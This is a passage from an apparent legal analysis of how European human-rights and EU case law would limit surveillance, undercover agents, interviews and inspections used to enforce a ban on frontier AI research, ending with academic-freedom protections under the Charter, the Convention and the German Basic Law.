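In *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* (2026), the Strasbourg court unanimously disagreed, and its judgment became final that May. An agent inside the association could read its messages, which count as correspondence, and would have long-term access to its office, which counts as its home. The government compared the agents to citizens who report a crime, but the judges replied that an officer would report more readily and systematically than a member of the public or a whistleblower. They held that the necessary safeguards depend on how far a method intrudes, whatever it is called, and that an agent can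 intrude as much as a telephone tap.

The regulations fell short in five ways. They allowed agents wherever there was a "proven operational need", so the agency could in theory target any organisation or person in Bulgaria. They set no time limit. The head of the agency decided on each placement without outside approval, and did not have to consider the privacy of the people affected or record the reasons. No independent body effectively supervised the agents, and nobody had an effective remedy. The government suggested that people could sue an agent who broke the law, but the judges saw "an air of unreality" in this because nobody would know who the agents were.

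The government argued that the regulations allowed agents only if the agency could not do its work in another way, but the regulations did not explain how to judge that. It also pointed out that there was no evidence of abuse, but the judges gave this little weight because the whole practice was secret. They did accept that an agency may have good reason never to tell an organisation that it had been infiltrated, since doing so would often reveal who the agent was.

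Vassileva (2026), in a commentary also titled *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria*, considers the main advance to be that the Court applied the *Zakharov* criteria to the physical presence of spies. Vassileva doubts that much will change in Bulgaria, which has failed for sixteen years to carry out another important judgment, and suspects that the Court was more willing to find fault because it already knew the failings of Bulgarian wiretapping. The judges based their decision on the text of the regulations, so a similar text would be at risk in any country, even if a government elsewhere might hope for a gentler review. In April 2026 the Court found a further violation in *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* (2026), which concerned the same agency's refusal to disclose whether it had gathered information.

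An agent hired as an engineer at an AI laboratory would see source code, internal chats and colleagues' private remarks. To avoid the Bulgarian faults, a statute would have to limit which laboratories the agency could enter, require a judge or another independent body to approve each placement for a fixed period, and give outside inspectors access to the records. The statute should also protect staff who handle legal advice, medical information or contacts with journalists.

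The judges did not decide whether an agency needs reasonable suspicion against an organisation before placing an agent there, and said that the requirements may differ from those for interception. A government could therefore argue that a laboratory's dangerous work justifies infiltration. But a resident auditor could do much of the same work openly, so the government would need a reason for secrecy, such as signs that the laboratory was deceiving its auditor.

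### Fake job offers

Scher also suggests sting operations, in which officials pretend to recruit for a secret project or try to rent chips for one. These are less of a problem for privacy than for the right to a fair trial. In *Lüdi v. Switzerland* (1992), the Strasbourg court found that an undercover officer who posed as a cocaine buyer did not interfere with the dealer's private life, because the dealer must have known he risked meeting the police.

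Officers must not incite the crime, however. In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), two plain-clothes policemen asked a man with no criminal record to get them heroin. He did so, and a court sentenced him to six years in prison. The Strasbourg court held that the trial had been unfair from the outset, since nothing suggested he would have committed the offence without the officers. In later cases it has looked for signs of pressure, such as repeating an offer after a refusal or raising the price well above the usual level.

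An official could therefore reply to someone already advertising chips for forbidden work, or join a project already under way. Sending tempting offers to everyone who had left an AI company would probably be incitement, and courts could not fairly convict anyone on the resulting evidence. The responses would also show only that people were willing to join a secret project, not that one existed.

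### Files on former researchers

MIRI's draft treaty would let officials monitor the employment of people who used to work on restricted topics, and an earlier text also covered their whereabouts. Most of these people would not be suspected of anything. The closest German precedent is a search for terrorists that drew on university records.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German police looked for "sleepers", terrorists living inconspicuously until someone activated them. They used *Rasterfahndung*, a dragnet search in which computers compare large sets of records with a profile. Universities, residents' registration offices and the national register of foreigners supplied the data. The profile covered Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students and came from certain countries. North Rhine-Westphalia alone collected about 5.2 million records and found 11,004 matches.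 Nationwide, 31,988 records went to the Federal Criminal Police Office, which compared them with lists such as holders of pilot's licences, but the search identified no sleepers.

A Moroccan student at Duisburg University challenged the court order behind the search, and the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in his favour in its *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006). It upheld the police statute but found that the lower courts had interpreted it too broadly. The police may run such a search only if there is a specific danger to interests such as life or the security of the state, meaning that facts make harm sufficiently probable in the foreseeable future. Neither the general threat of terrorism since 2001 nor foreign-policy tensions were enough.

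The judges accepted that the graver the possible harm, the less probable it has to be to justify state action. But they held that "the requirement of sufficient probability cannot be dispensed with" even for exceptionally weighty interests, and that the state's duty to protect its citizens cannot make the limits on its powers meaningless. This holding is the strongest German answer to the claim that an AI catastrophe would be so bad that any precaution is proportionate.

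The search was particularly intrusive for two reasons, and only the first would apply to a file on former AI researchers. First, sleepers behave normally, so the police were in effect looking for people who had done nothing unusual. Similarly, a scientist's move from an AI company to a hospital looks the same whether it is genuine or a cover. Second, the profile stigmatised Muslims by singling them out. A list based on professional experience would not do that, and experience is more closely connected with the danger than religion is, since a covert project needs experts.

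The leading Strasbourg case on tracking movements also concerns a list of people chosen for their activities. Sergey Shimovolos headed a human-rights group in Nizhny Novgorod. In 2007 the police entered his name in a "Surveillance Database", under the heading "Human Rights Activists", and received an automatic alert whenever he bought a train or plane ticket. When he then travelled to Samara, where the opposition planned a rally during an EU-Russia summit, police checked his papers three times on the way and held him at a police station for about 45 minutes.

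In *Shimovolos v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated Shimovolos's rights to private life and liberty. The Russian courts had reasoned that the police database recorded only his professional and public trips, but the Strasbourg judges held that systematically collecting such data also interferes with private life. The interference was unlawful because the interior ministry had never published the order governing the database. His detention was unlawful because the right to liberty does not permit "general prevention" against a category of people whom the authorities consider dangerous. By that reasoning, police could not hold former AI researchers for questioning merely because of their former jobs.

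The judges decided the privacy complaint on the ground that the order was secret, so they did not decide whether a published law could allow such tracking. In *Uzun v. Germany* (2010), the Court accepted satellite tracking of a man whom the police suspected of taking part in bomb attacks. They had tracked his accomplice's car for about three months after other methods failed. A state would therefore have a good case for tracking one researcher if evidence connected that person with a secret project.

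Protocol No. 4 to the Convention also limits monitoring by protecting the right to move within a country and to leave it, although the United Kingdom and Switzerland are not parties to it. In *Shimovolos* the Court saw no need to decide whether ticket alerts infringe this right. In *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018), it found that Russia had violated the right by barring people who had once had access to state secrets from all private travel abroad for years. By analogy, a state could hardly impose a blanket travel ban to stop a researcher from taking training methods to a foreign project. Requiring researchers to report journeys would intrude less, but the state would still need a good reason for each person.

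### Are tens of thousands of people a target?

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, so the group whose activities warrant monitoring is limited. A government could conclude that monitoring all of them is targeted surveillance, unlike the mass storage of telephone records.

The German police ended up with a similar number of records in their national file, almost 32,000. The Federal Constitutional Court objected that nothing even remotely suggested these people were sleepers. The Russian database contained only about 3,800 names, according to press reports cited in Shimovolos. A smaller group means less total harm, but it does not give the authorities a reason to suspect any particular member.

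The argument is stronger when it relies on the group's connection with the danger. Expertise in training frontier models could be the kind of objective criterion that the Court of Justice accepts for targeted data retention. But that rule only lets states order companies to store data, and does not allow an agency to follow the whole group.

Scher estimates that a ban would reduce the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative. If effort corresponded roughly to people, a list of 30,000 researchers would contain between 300 and 3,000 violators and at least 27,000 people who obeyed the law. A government could fairly say that this is a far higher share of violators than the dragnet found, but monitoring everyone on the list would still mean watching at least nine innocent people for every violator.

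The kind of data collected matters as much as the number of people monitored. A published law requiring former staff of the largest AI laboratories to report a new employer once a year, for a limited period, would reveal little about them and might well survive a human-rights challenge. Continuous tracking of their movements would probably not survive one unless an independent body approved it for each person.

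### Compulsory interviews

Scher proposes interviewing researchers to find out whether they have done forbidden work since the ban began. If that work were a crime, officials would be asking people whether they had committed a crime.

The right to a fair trial includes the right to remain silent and not to incriminate oneself. In *Saunders v. the United Kingdom* (1996), government inspectors had questioned the former head of the brewing company Guinness about a takeover. He had to answer or risk up to two years in prison, and prosecutors later used the transcripts at his trial. The Strasbourg court found the trial unfair because his answers were used to convict him, but it did not object to the inspectors' power to demand them. The Court of Justice went further in *DB v. Consob* (2021). The Italian financial regulator had fined a man for declining to answer its questions, and the court held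 that authorities may not punish individuals for refusing to give answers that could establish their own liability for an offence with criminal penalties.

A legislature could resolve this by barring prosecutors from using the answers. The German Constitutional Court took that approach in 1981 for bankrupts, who must tell their creditors everything but whose answers cannot be used to convict them. An inspectorate might accept this restriction, since finding a secret project matters more than punishing one engineer. Under MIRI's draft treaty, however, American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and a German rule on evidence would not bind prosecutors in those countries. A researcher could reasonably refuse to answer without a guarantee from those countries as well.

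Interviews also interfere with privacy, even if nobody uses the answers in court. British law allowed officers at ports and airports to question travellers for up to nine hours, without suspicion, to find out whether they were terrorists. Refusing to answer was an offence. In *Beghal v. the United Kingdom* (2019), the Strasbourg court held that the lack of a suspicion requirement did not by itself make the power unlawful. It found a violation because officers could question people for hours without a lawyer and courts had little opportunity to review their decisions. A short interview by appointment, with a lawyer present and published limits on the questions, would be much easier to defend.

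Lie detector tests would be harder to justify. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the highest court for criminal cases, held in 1998 that polygraph results are wholly unsuitable as evidence, even if the accused volunteers for the test. Britain requires some convicted sex offenders and terrorists to take polygraph tests after release, but former AI researchers have no conviction that could justify testing them.

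Voluntary tests also raise the question of whether consent is free. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which Hungarian authorities had used psychological personality tests to assess a Nigerian asylum seeker's claim to be gay. It held that his consent was not necessarily free, because he depended on the outcome, and that the intrusion was disproportionate. A researcher who needed clearance to keep working would be under similar pressure. Scher wants polygraph results used only to prompt further investigation, but an unreliable test would then expose innocent people to more surveillance.

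### Whistleblowers as a milder means

Before a state plants agents or follows researchers, a court would ask whether protecting insiders who come forward would work as well. European law already gives such insiders considerable protection.

Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg and gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly tax returns of multinational companies, which revealed legal practices. A court there fined him €1,000. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the Grand Chamber held by twelve votes to five that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. It weighed the public interest in the information against the harm to PwC, and considered whether he had other channels for disclosure, whether the documents were genuine, whether he acted in good faith and how severe the penalty was. Information about lawful conduct can be in the public interest if the conduct raises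 serious debate, so an engineer who revealed alarming but legal experiments might have protection too.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive gives firmer guarantees. It protects employees, contractors and former staff who have reasonable grounds to believe their report is true, and lets them go straight to the authorities. They may go to the press if the authorities do not act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. An employer who dismisses a whistleblower must prove that the report was not the reason. Article 87 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, extends the directive to reports of breaches of that act.

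This whistleblower protection has gaps where advocates of a halt would need it most. The AI Act generally exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, so a secret experiment would often not breach it. An engineer would probably be protected for reporting that a company had failed to notify the Commission of a very large training run, but not for reporting that a colleague was testing a more efficient algorithm on eight chips. If the EU banned such research, it would have to extend the directive to the new law to protect people who report breaches.

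The directive also leaves classified information and most national security matters to the member states, and the violator Scher considers most dangerous is a state with a secret project. Insiders in such a project would have to rely on the Convention. In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), the Strasbourg court protected an intelligence officer who had publicly revealed illegal telephone tapping, after finding that he had no effective official channel for reporting it.

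Scher would offer insiders money and asylum to come forward. The payments would follow the example of an American financial regulator that gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Rewards could weaken a whistleblower's case at the European Court of Human Rights, which gives less protection to people who act for personal gain. Under the EU directive, a whistleblower's motive does not matter, so a legislature that offered rewards should write equivalent protection into its own law.

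A government could answer that whistleblowers are not an equally effective alternative. A small team of committed people may keep its secret, and a project in which AI systems do most of the research may have very few insiders who could report it. But whistleblowing can make the more intrusive methods lawful. If an engineer reports that a former colleague is training a forbidden model in a rented warehouse, a judge has the facts about a named person and place that *Zakharov* requires for a warrant.

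## Could inspectors enter a laboratory and copy its files?

European courts would have little reason to object to a warrant to search one suspicious warehouse, but the compulsory records and resident auditors that Scher also proposes would mostly affect organisations that nobody suspects of breaking a rule. Tax officials and competition authorities already enter companies and copy files, sometimes without a judge's approval, so the rulings on their inspections are the nearest precedents.

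### Offices, homes and work emails

In 1986 German police searched the Freiburg office of a lawyer, Gottfried Niemietz, including his clients' files, to find out who had signed an insulting letter to a judge. In *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), the European Court of Human Rights held that the words "private life" and "home" in Article 8 can cover business premises. It reasoned that people form many of their relationships at work, and that a person's work is not always separate from the rest of their life. Germany lost because the warrant was too broad and the search had intruded on professional secrecy.

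In 2002 the Strasbourg court extended the protection of homes to companies' own offices. The protection is weaker for offices than for homes. According to a Council of Europe summary, the state's power to interfere "might be more far-reaching" where business premises are concerned.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reached a similar position in 1971, in a case about a dry cleaner's. The Basic Law's protection of the home covers business premises, but officials inspecting a business need not meet the strict conditions for searching a home. A statute must clearly set out the purpose, object and scope of the inspection, which must be necessary for that purpose and take place during normal business hours.

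The law protects private homes more strongly than ordinary business premises. Germany's Basic Law requires a judge to order a search of a home unless delay would be dangerous, and Portuguese competition law requires a court's approval to inspect homes, banks, law firms and medical practices. Eight leading chips could fit in a spare room, so the small experiments that are hardest to detect could also take place in homes.

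### Business emails and private phones

Portugal's competition authority suspected some companies of fixing prices for Covid-19 tests and for the remote reading of medical scans, and a payment company of abusing its market power. With a public prosecutor's approval, its inspectors examined employees' emails and seized files at the companies' offices. The companies argued that only a judge could approve this.

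The Court of Justice disagreed in *Imagens Médicas Integradas* on 16 July 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Inspections by a competition authority* (2026), the Charter protects work emails as communications even when they concern only business. *VBB on Competition Law* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, adds that this protection applies even if the employer bans private use. But an authority may seize such emails without a judge's prior approval if the law strictly limits its powers and a court can fully review the seizure afterwards.

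The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest July 2026* (2026) sets out how the judges applied the Charter's test. Portuguese competition law provided a legal basis. The seizures left the essence of the rights intact, because inspectors had limited access and could use the data only to identify anticompetitive conduct. Fair competition is an aim EU law recognises, and no milder method would have worked as well. The balance also favoured the authority, largely because of the usual safeguards. Van Bael & Bellis mention two: an inspection must rest on reasonable suspicion, and searches of computers must use keywords tied to the subject of the investigation. The later review must let a court decide whether the evidence is admissible. The prosecutor's approval helped limit the inspections but could not replace that review.

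The judges made an exception for phones, computers and storage devices belonging to managers and employees. These devices may contain photographs, browsing histories and private messages, so a court or an independent administrative body must approve access beforehand. Inspectors can seal a device while they wait for approval.

In *Landeck* (2024), Austrian customs officers found 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel, and the police seized the addressee's phone and tried to unlock it without asking a prosecutor or a judge. The Court of Justice held that police need prior approval from a court or independent body to access data on a phone, except in justified urgent cases, and that this requirement applies even if the attempt fails.

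Lawyers disagree about whether later court review is enough when inspectors search company phones that staff also use privately, which most engineers at an AI laboratory probably carry. Van Bael & Bellis assume it is. Freshfields' *Beyond or within reach* (2026) calls the question open, though the firm thinks the stricter rule could arguably apply. Schönherr's *Privacy at risk in Czech dawn raids* (2026) argues that private data on the device is decisive, whoever owns it, and that an authority cannot act as its own independent reviewer. Schönherr has the better argument on ownership, because the judges justified the exception by what the data reveal about a person, which does not depend on who paid for the phone.

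The exception also has a weaker legal status than the rest of the ruling. Macfarlanes' *CJEU confirms competition authorities’ information-gathering powers* says that it appears in the judges' reasoning and not in the binding part of the judgment, although the firm expects later courts to follow it. It also describes *Vivendi/Lagardère*, an EU merger case in which the European Commission sent written demands that covered staff's personal devices. The General Court, the EU's lower court, treated later court review as a fundamental safeguard and did not mention prior approval. An inspectorate might therefore try to use a written demand to get private messages that it could not take during a visit.

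States outside the EU may go further. Raa and Matre report in *The Norwegian Supreme Court clarifies when the tax administration may access personal mobile phones* that a committee of Norway's Supreme Court decided by two votes to one in April 2026 that tax officials may sometimes copy a manager's private phone if it probably contains business information.

It is unclear how far an AI inspectorate could rely on the Portuguese case. The Charter would probably apply even to a purely national ban on restricted research, but it is less clear that such a ban resembles competition law. Competition authorities mostly fine companies, whereas several of the proposals would punish individuals. Advocate General Medina suggested that a judge should approve a seizure in advance if it could expose individuals to criminal liability. The Court did not adopt the suggestion, but Freshfields argues that criminal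 investigations of individuals need more control by judges than investigations of a business. An inspectorate that could only fine companies would have a much stronger basis for relying on the case than one that prepared prosecutions of engineers.

### When the law leaves everything to the inspectors

Between 2018 and 2022 Italian tax officials and the Revenue Police entered the premises of twelve companies and one sole trader. They copied servers, sealed documents in cabinets and, in one case, copied the employees' identity papers. Some authorisations gave a reason, such as low declared income, while others referred only to an "autonomous initiative" of the Revenue Police.

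In *Italgomme Pneumatici and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of Article 8 because Italian law gave officials unlimited discretion. The law let them enter business premises "at any time" and examine any document they considered relevant. Italy's highest court had held that the authorisation for an inspection did not need to give reasons, and that the Revenue Police did not need written authorisation.

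It also found no effective review by a court. The tax courts could consider an inspection only if it led to a tax demand, which might come years later. The government had no example of a civil court helping a business in the applicants' position, and the taxpayers' ombudsman could only make recommendations.

The government pointed to official guidelines for choosing which companies to inspect, based on their size and the risk of tax evasion. The judges accepted that such guidelines might be enough if they bound the authorities, but these did not. The judges also noted that nobody could check the selection without public information about which businesses inspectors visit.

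Because the fault lay in the law itself, the court told Italy what to change:

- The rules must set out when officials may inspect a business, and officials must justify each inspection under those rules.
- Safeguards must prevent indiscriminate access, or at least stop officials from keeping and using unrelated documents.
- By the start of the inspection at the latest, the business must learn the reasons and scope, its right to professional help and the consequences of refusing.
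- A business that thinks inspectors are breaking the law must be able to get a quick and binding decision before the inspection ends.

Competition inspections have breached the European Convention on Human Rights for similar reasons. In *Delta Pekárny v. the Czech Republic* (2014), no judge had approved the inspection of a bakery company, no court had effectively reviewed whether it was necessary, and no rules governed the destruction of copies. A clause allowing inspectors to "enter any AI laboratory at any time to verify compliance" would repeat most of these faults, even if it were a response to grave danger.

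The Strasbourg court allows broader searches when a threat is urgent. In *Sher and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2015), it accepted fairly broad warrants to search homes because police suspected an imminent terrorist attack and could not know in advance what would turn out to matter. Inspectors with evidence that somebody was about to release a dangerous model could probably get a similarly broad warrant, but they could not rely on the ruling for routine checks.

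### Copying the whole server

In *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), three Norwegian companies lost their challenge at the European Court of Human Rights to a demand for a copy of everything on their shared server. The tax authorities had made the demand in March 2004 to audit one of the companies. The companies objected that the server also held private emails, letters to lawyers and other companies' documents, and two of them offered to point out the relevant parts.

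The judges gave their reasons in the judgment, which is on the legal database BAILII. The companies had not clearly separated their archives, so the officials did not have to rely on the taxpayers' own account of where the relevant files were. Tax law limited the purpose of the copy to finding documents that mattered for the assessment. Officials could not demand an archive belonging entirely to somebody else, and had to stay within one company's area where the areas were clearly separate. The companies could also complain and go to court, and the tax authorities had no power to take the copy by force. The companies argued that copying was only a convenience, since officials did it in fewer than one audit in ten, but the judges were not persuaded.

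An AI company often keeps permitted and restricted experiments in the same code repository, which resembles the mixed archive in the Norwegian case. The company could therefore hardly insist that inspectors copy only the files it selects. A cloud company usually stores each customer's files separately, so an inspectorate investigating one customer should not get the others' data.

Copying everything can still go too far. In an Austrian case described in LawEuro's *Factsheet*, the Strasbourg court found it excessive that the authorities had seized and examined all the data from a law office without giving particular reasons for so wide a search. After Ireland's competition authority took an executive's entire mailbox from a cement company, the Irish Supreme Court set limits on the use of material outside an inspection's scope in *CRH plc v CCPC* (2017), as the Irish law firm Arthur Cox (2026)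 notes.

Copying model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, is riskier than copying tax records because anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. An inspectorate that collected copies from every laboratory would be an attractive target for thieves, and a theft could spread the systems the inspectorate was meant to contain. Examining the weights on the company's own machines would usually be safer and less intrusive, so a court might find copying them unnecessary even if it allowed inspectors to copy the company's emails.

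### What the EU can already demand

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require documents and information from providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. Under Article 92, its AI Office can test a model itself after consulting a board of member states' representatives. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, an annotated online text, the office can do this either to judge whether the provider complies with the act, when the information obtained under Article 91 is not enough, or to investigate risks to the whole EU from one of the most powerful models.

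The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission may ask for, among other things, the source code, the weights, the machines that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's state while it is running. It may ask for every level of access that the provider grants its own employees. The Commission can appoint outside experts to test the model. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

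These powers apply to providers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, including foreign ones. They do not apply to cloud companies as such or to individual researchers. They also do not apply to a laboratory that keeps its models to itself, because the act generally exempts research before release. None of these powers lets officials enter a building. The EU legislature gave the Commission that power in competition law and over large online platforms, but not over AI models.

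The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and the implementing regulation on 10 August. The Commission does not have to announce a request for access, so it may already have used the powers without the public knowing. No court has yet ruled on them.

| What the rulings require | What the AI Act and the 2026 regulation provide |
|---|---|
| Stated reasons | The request must give its legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and the possible fines |
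| Limited scope | Access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation |
| Approval beforehand, or full court review afterwards | Nobody outside the Commission has to approve; the company can challenge the decision in the General Court |
| Protection of unrelated and confidential material | Experts must keep secrets and follow security protocols; the Commission must protect business secrets |
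| A chance to respond | At least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages, with access to the Commission's file |

As written, the powers would probably survive a human-rights challenge. Code and weights usually reveal much less about people than emails do, and the Commission cannot take them by force. When checking compliance, it must first try to get what it needs from documents, the kind of milder step that a necessity test requires. Unlike most people, a company that receives a Commission decision can challenge it directly in the EU courts.

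Employees of an AI company can sometimes read users' conversations with a model, so "all levels of access" might let officials read them too. But a court would probably interpret the phrase narrowly, because the regulation concerns access to the model and ties that access to the aims of the evaluation.

The other problem concerns records. The Commission may order a company to switch off any logging that would track what the Commission's testers do. This is sensible because a company that saw the test questions could train its model to pass them. But the regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own log. If a company later complained that the testers had exceeded their mandate, the General Court might have little evidence to examine, even though effective review afterwards is what makes up for the lack of a judge's approval beforehand. A log that the Commission kept and could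 show to the court would solve the problem without revealing the tests.

### Surprise inspections

A state that wanted physical inspections of AI laboratories would need a new law, which it could model on competition law or tax law. Competition inspectors may arrive unannounced but must already have a reasonable suspicion. Tax inspectors need no suspicion, because their audits check returns that the taxpayer had a duty to file accurately. The European Court of Human Rights applies its guarantees less strictly to tax audits for the same reason. If a law required laboratories to declare their large experiments, inspectors could argue that their visits check the declarations in the same way, but this argument would not apply to a laboratory with nothing to declare.

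Rules for hazardous installations are another possible model. A French law of 1976 let inspectors visit the sites they supervised at any time. One operator, fined 6,000 francs for running a site without prior notice, objected, but a French court ruled that the rules on searches did not bind the inspector, according to a judgment quoted on the legal database Lexploria. Since *Italgomme*, the words "at any time" are unlikely to be enough. The law would also need criteria for choosing sites, a written reason for each visit and a court that could intervene.

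Choosing laboratories at random would deter cheating best, but chance would then be the only reason for visiting a particular laboratory. The Strasbourg court has not ruled on whether that is a sufficient reason. A published lottery, with odds weighted by how much computing each laboratory controls, might satisfy the court because outsiders could check that inspectors were not singling out a critic of the government.

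The German condition that visits take place during normal business hours would restrict inspections of offices more than inspections of data centres, which run all night. An inspector could reasonably enter a data centre at 3 a.m. to see which jobs the chips were running, but would need a better reason to search offices at that hour.

### Auditors who stay

No European court has ruled on embedding auditors with AI researchers, but some other European industries already have permanent inspectors. State vets work in slaughterhouses during slaughter. Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty, which governs civil nuclear energy in the EU, gives inspectors access "at all times" to places, data and people connected with nuclear materials. They have been continuously present at the French reprocessing plant at La Hague. If an operator refuses entry, the Commission must ask the President of the Court of Justice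 for an order, although in an emergency it can issue one itself and seek approval afterwards.

These inspectors mostly watch things such as carcasses and containers of plutonium, but an auditor at an AI laboratory would watch people exchange ideas, since much of the work takes place in code reviews, chat channels and meetings. The longer the auditor stays, the harder it becomes to treat the arrangement as a series of visits to business premises rather than continuous surveillance of staff. In the Montenegrin case, even cameras in lecture halls interfered with teachers' private life.

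A law could reduce the intrusion by defining what auditors see. They could have standing access to records of computing use, training code and the list of current experiments. They would need a written reason linked to a particular experiment to read staff messages, and independent approval to open a device containing private data. The law should also set an end date for each placement, require fresh reasons for renewal, and let staff as well as the company complain to a court. *Imagens Médicas* suggests a further limit, that auditors may use what they learn only to enforce the AI rules. This would bar them from telling the immigration office about a researcher's expired visa.

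MIRI's draft treaty gives auditors from the United States and China as one example. Euratom inspectors must let officials of the host state accompany them if the state asks, provided this does not delay them, and an AI treaty could include the same rule. Court review would be more difficult because international inspectors normally have immunity from the courts of the country they visit. But the host state could require its own agency to authorise each demand the foreign auditors made, and the laboratory could challenge the agency's decision.

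### Trade secrets and forced answers

Companies cannot refuse an inspection merely because their files contain trade secrets. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 does not affect rules that require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities. The law mainly controls what officials may do with the secrets afterwards.

Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission must check whether an expert has had a contract with any provider during at least the previous twelve months. If it brings proceedings against a company, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted file. For three years after the investigation, they must tell the Commission if they go to work for that company or another in the same market. Similar rules would make sense for resident auditors, because they would learn more about a laboratory than any outside lawyer and its competitors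 would be keen to hire them.

During a short-notice inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host state may protect secrets by covering sensitive displays, putting away papers and logging off computers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. These measures would help less in an AI laboratory, where the evidence is on the computers. The automated scanning that Scher prefers would protect secrets better, though inspectors would still have to examine the code behind each alert.

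Companies have a weaker right to silence than individuals. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may make a company hand over documents and state facts, even if these later help to prove an infringement, but may not force it to admit the infringement. An inspectorate could therefore require a laboratory to say which experiments it had run on certain chips in March, but not whether it had broken the ban. An individual engineer can refuse to give answers that might establish their own guilt.

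Existing files get less protection than spoken answers. In *De Legé v. the Netherlands* (2022), a court had ordered a Dutch taxpayer, under threat of penalties, to hand over statements from a bank account in Luxembourg. The Strasbourg court found no violation of the right to a fair trial, because the authorities already knew that the account existed and asked for specific documents rather than going on a "fishing expedition". Inspectors could probably require an engineer to produce the log of a training run they already knew about. But if they threatened the engineer with a fine for not handing over "all evidence of restricted research", a court might treat the demand as forcing a confession.

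## What does academic freedom add?

A law on AI inspections would cover universities as well as companies, and researchers could object that the state is interfering with science, an argument taxpayers cannot use against an audit. The Charter and the Basic Law each protect science by name. The Convention does not mention science, so the Strasbourg Court protects academics through freedom of expression. All three texts allow limits on these protections, but they differ in the reasons a government may give for them.

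### The Charter and the Central European University

Article 13 of the Charter provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and that academic freedom "shall be respected". Kende and Puskas (2020) note that no European court had applied the article to a state measure limiting a university's autonomy until the Court of Justice decided *Commission v Hungary* in October 2020.

The Central European University taught in Budapest under American accreditation. In 2017, Hungary passed a law that let universities from outside the European Economic Area award degrees there only if Hungary and the university's home country had agreed to be bound by a treaty. The law also required foreign universities to teach in their home country, which the Central European University did not do. The European Commission sued Hungary over the law.

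Hungary argued that the Charter did not apply to its law. The Court of Justice (2020) held that a state implements EU law when it carries out the EU's trade agreements, and also when it restricts a single-market freedom and tries to justify the restriction on public-interest grounds. A national AI law that kept a French company from opening a laboratory in Poland would therefore probably fall under the Charter, even if no EU legislation dealt with AI research.

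The judges took the content of academic freedom from the Strasbourg court's rulings on free expression and added an organisational side. They found that Hungary's rules limited academic freedom because they could deprive universities of the "autonomous organisational structure" needed for research and teaching, even though Hungary had not told anyone what to study. By analogy, a monitoring scheme could limit academic freedom without prescribing research questions.

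The ruling gives less guidance on how to weigh academic freedom against a real danger. Hungary had cited public order, the prevention of deception and the quality of teaching, but had not shown that the universities threatened any of these. The Court found that the rules served no recognised public interest, so it had no such interest to weigh against academic freedom. A government that could point to documented AI incidents would start from a much better position.

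The judgment also came late. According to the European University Association's *EU court rules education amendments unlawful*, the Hungarian law led the university to move most of its operations to Vienna. *Decline of academic freedom in Hungary* (Khalesi, 2026) calls the Commission's capacity to uphold academic freedom there "underwhelming". Researchers who objected to a monitoring law could likewise wait several years to win, and some would have left by then.

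### The Convention: academics as speakers

Mustafa Erdoğan, a Turkish professor of constitutional law, published an article attacking his country's constitutional court for dissolving a political party. Some of the judges sued him and won damages. In *Mustafa Erdoğan and Others v. Turkey* (2014), the Strasbourg Court found that the award violated freedom of expression. It held that academics may voice controversial or unpopular opinions in their fields of research and expertise.

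An earlier case, *Altuğ Taner Akçam v. Turkey* (2011), is closer to monitoring. Akçam, a historian, studied the mass killing of Armenians in 1915, and Turkish law made it a crime to denigrate "Turkishness". Prosecutors investigated him but did not charge him. He told the Court that he had stopped writing on the subject for fear of prosecution. The Court accepted that this fear was itself an interference, and found the offence too vague to satisfy the requirement of legality. An AI researcher who abandoned a lawful topic because a vague ban might cover it could make the same argument.

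Freedom of expression clearly covers publishing and debating research, but running an AI experiment expresses little until somebody describes it. The European Court of Human Rights would probably deal with most monitoring under the right to privacy, as it did with the cameras in Montenegrin lecture halls, and treat the effect on research as an aggravating factor.

### The Basic Law: only another constitutional value will do

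Article 5(3) of the Basic Law declares research and teaching free. Unlike many basic rights, it has no clause that lets parliament limit it by ordinary statute. Horn (2012) compares the hurdles to limiting it with those that protect art and religion. *Freedom of Scientific Research and its Restrictions in German Constitutional Law* (2006) explains that lawmakers cannot apply the limits on another right, such as free speech, because the Basic Law sets the limits for each right separately. Academic freedom can therefore be limited only where it conflicts with something else that the constitution protects, such as life, health, privacy or human dignity.

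The German Constitutional Court laid the foundations in its university judgment of 29 May 1973. Lower Saxony had given students, assistants and other staff votes in university bodies alongside the professors. According to *Konstante im Wandel* (Geis 2023), 398 academics complained and won in part. The court defined science as every serious, planned attempt to find the truth. It protected the choice of questions and methods, the assessment of results and their publication, and gave everyone engaged in science a right to resist any state influence on that process.

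The 1978 decision concerned a Hessian law that required university researchers and teachers to consider the social consequences of scientific knowledge. They also had to inform a university body if they learned of results that could, if used irresponsibly, seriously endanger health, life or peaceful coexistence. Professors complained that the state was steering their work. The court upheld the law but interpreted it narrowly, as not letting anyone dictate topics or conclusions. Susanne Baer (2017), then a judge of the court, wrote that such a duty to reflect and inform is not censorship.

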